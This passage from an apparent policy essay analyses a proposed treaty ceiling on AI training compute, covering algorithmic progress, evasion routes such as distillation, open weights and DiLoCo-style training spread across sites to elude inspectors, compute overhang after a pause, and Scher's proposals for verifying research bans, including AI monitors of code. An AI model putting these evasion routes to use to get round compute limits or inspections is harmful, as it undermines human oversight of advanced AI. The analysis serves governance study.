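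He counted only published experiments, which leaves out many failures and much of the later testing at larger scale. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, someone with a few chips could invent the next Transformer without noticing how good it was.

Rates of 16 or 60 therefore look unlikely to last under a ceiling. A rate between 1.5 and 3 seems more plausible, and a model allowed under the treaty's ceiling would then match Grok 4 in roughly 6 to 15 years. AI systems that do research could shorten this, especially if progress comes mainly from better data, because filtering text and testing the result are easy to automate.

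### Ways round the ceiling

A developer can also get better results from a model by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Since 2024, companies have sold models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this reasoning improves a model about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would. Grok 4 already reasons in this way, so a model trained within the limit would catch up with it faster only by reasoning for longer. Scher describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen series that used about a tenth of the training compute of a model released seven and a half months earlier, yet outperformed it. The newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

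*Distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs, can save even more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which took 3% as much compute to train as the model it learned from and kept 97% of that model's ability. DeepSeek made the small model that did so well at competition mathematics by training an existing model on the reasoning of a much larger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training.

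Distillation mostly helps a small model approach its teacher. It could therefore help legal models catch up with Grok 4, but would do much less to take them past the best existing model. Governments could also require companies to watch for customers who collect answers on a large scale, though this is much harder when anyone can download the teacher model.

Developers have already published the parameters of several well-known models, including some that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. No government can recall every copy. Anyone who has a copy can train it further, so a limit has to apply to the original and new training combined. Otherwise a developer could take a model already over the limit and legally add almost another 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

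Someone willing to break the rules could spread a training run over many sites. Normally the chips have to exchange data constantly, which is why companies put them in one building. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers in several countries. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% of the treaty's ceiling. The operations count towards the limit wherever they happen, but inspectors are less likely to find ten small groups of chips than one large one.

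### When a pause ends

Some people object that a delay would make the eventual danger worse by creating an *overhang*. They argue that chips and ideas would accumulate while nobody was allowed to use them for large training runs, so AI would improve very suddenly when the limit ended. Sam Altman made a version of this argument in 2023, writing that building advanced AI sooner would probably make the transition slower because there would be less unused computing power.

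Suppose companies can afford a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect, and the size of run they can afford doubles every year because they keep buying chips to serve their customers. After five years they can afford 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the limit is then suddenly removed, the largest run can grow 16,000-fold at once. Normally, with training runs growing about fourfold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute would take nearly four years to grow that much. The sudden jump would give people far less chance to notice faults in weaker systems and correct them, and Nicholas Agar's main hope for keeping AI safe was that they would do so.

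Governments could instead raise the limit gradually. If they let it rise tenfold every six months, the same 16,000-fold increase would take about two years, and they could stop if a new model did something alarming. Fewer chips and ideas would probably accumulate than the example assumes, since investors have less reason to fund either when nobody can build a stronger model. Even after the jump, machines need not be more capable than they would have been without the pause, and people would have had five more years to prepare.

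These replies are less convincing if the limit collapses. A government that left the treaty could use all the chips in its monitored buildings the next day, and its rivals would have little time to respond. The overhang is therefore a good reason to restrict the building of new chips as well as their use, and to agree in advance on how a pause will end, but it is a weaker reason to have no pause at all.

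### Lowering the ceiling

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, governments could keep effective compute constant by dividing the ceiling by g each year. The draft treaty allows its members to change the limits. If g is 3, the ceiling would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in just over four years. If g is 16, the same fall would take 20 months. With a ceiling of 10²² FLOP, even the small groups of chips that the treaty exempts could break the limit, so inspectors would have to monitor them too.

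Officials would also have to decide how fast to lower the limit, and the best estimates of g range from 3 to 60. If they divide the limit by 3 each year while methods improve sixfold, effective compute doubles every year and grows about 500-fold in nine years. They could test new models regularly and lower the limit faster if the models had improved, but the better models would already exist by then.

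As the limit on computing power fell, it would also affect more people who have no interest in superintelligence. A hospital that retrains its scan-reading system every few years might find that repeating its last training run had become illegal. Lowering the limit delays dangerous systems, but each further reduction is harder to enforce and stops more harmless work.

### Restricting research

The draft treaty would therefore also ban some research into better methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance but does not decide which research to ban. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, though other ways of counting give figures from thousands to tens of millions.

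Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments already know how to use both. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. He is less keen on lie detectors, which scientists don't consider reliable for screening staff, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt an investigation.

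At companies that inspectors already know about, AI programs could read all the code and report only what looked like forbidden research, so that inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Other programs could check whether people were asking AI models to do such research. Companies would have to prove that the checks always ran, and the checking programs would have to be impossible to fool. Many methods for monitoring chips also need much more development before anyone can rely on them.

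Inspectors could also review the code for every training run in the large monitored data centres and reject any run that used a new method. A secret group might still invent a new method, but it couldn't use that method in those centres. This would be especially effective if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods help mainly at large scale.

The hardest problem is a secret data centre. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of eight H100s, and eight were enough for about half the innovations Barnett studied. For now, a secret project also needs skilled people, who may reveal it. If AI systems learn to do the research without people, the project will need only chips. To prevent AI systems from learning this, Scher suggests limiting programming code to, say, 5% of a model's training data and testing whether the model can do AI research. The limit would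 make AI much worse at programming, one of its most useful jobs, and a model that fails the test may still be able to do the research.

A ban could slow research even if some people evaded it, because most scientists don't want to go to prison and investors would take their money elsewhere. Scher guesses that work on the most advanced AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. If efficiency had been rising threefold a year and progress slowed in proportion, a drop to 10% would lengthen the 5.7 years in the table to 57. But a tenth of the researchers would probably make more than a tenth of the progress, because they would start with the most promising ideas.

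Some of Scher's measures could greatly restrict scientific freedom. They would require researchers to register their plans, submit results for review before publishing them, and let inspectors monitor their work computers. In the strictest version, researchers would work in secure rooms without their own phones. American law already treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and since 1951 it has let the government block the publication of sensitive patent applications. But few people outside weapons laboratories need to know how to design a warhead, while a better way to train a neural network can also help people who forecast the weather or study proteins.

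It may be impossible to ban only the dangerous part of AI research. A safety researcher who finds out why a model lies may also find out how to make it more capable. Scher warns that governments could use powers to restrict research for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could stop harmless work by mistake. Bill Joy called in 2000 for limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. A limit on chips seemed to avoid the need for such limits, but it may not last long without them.
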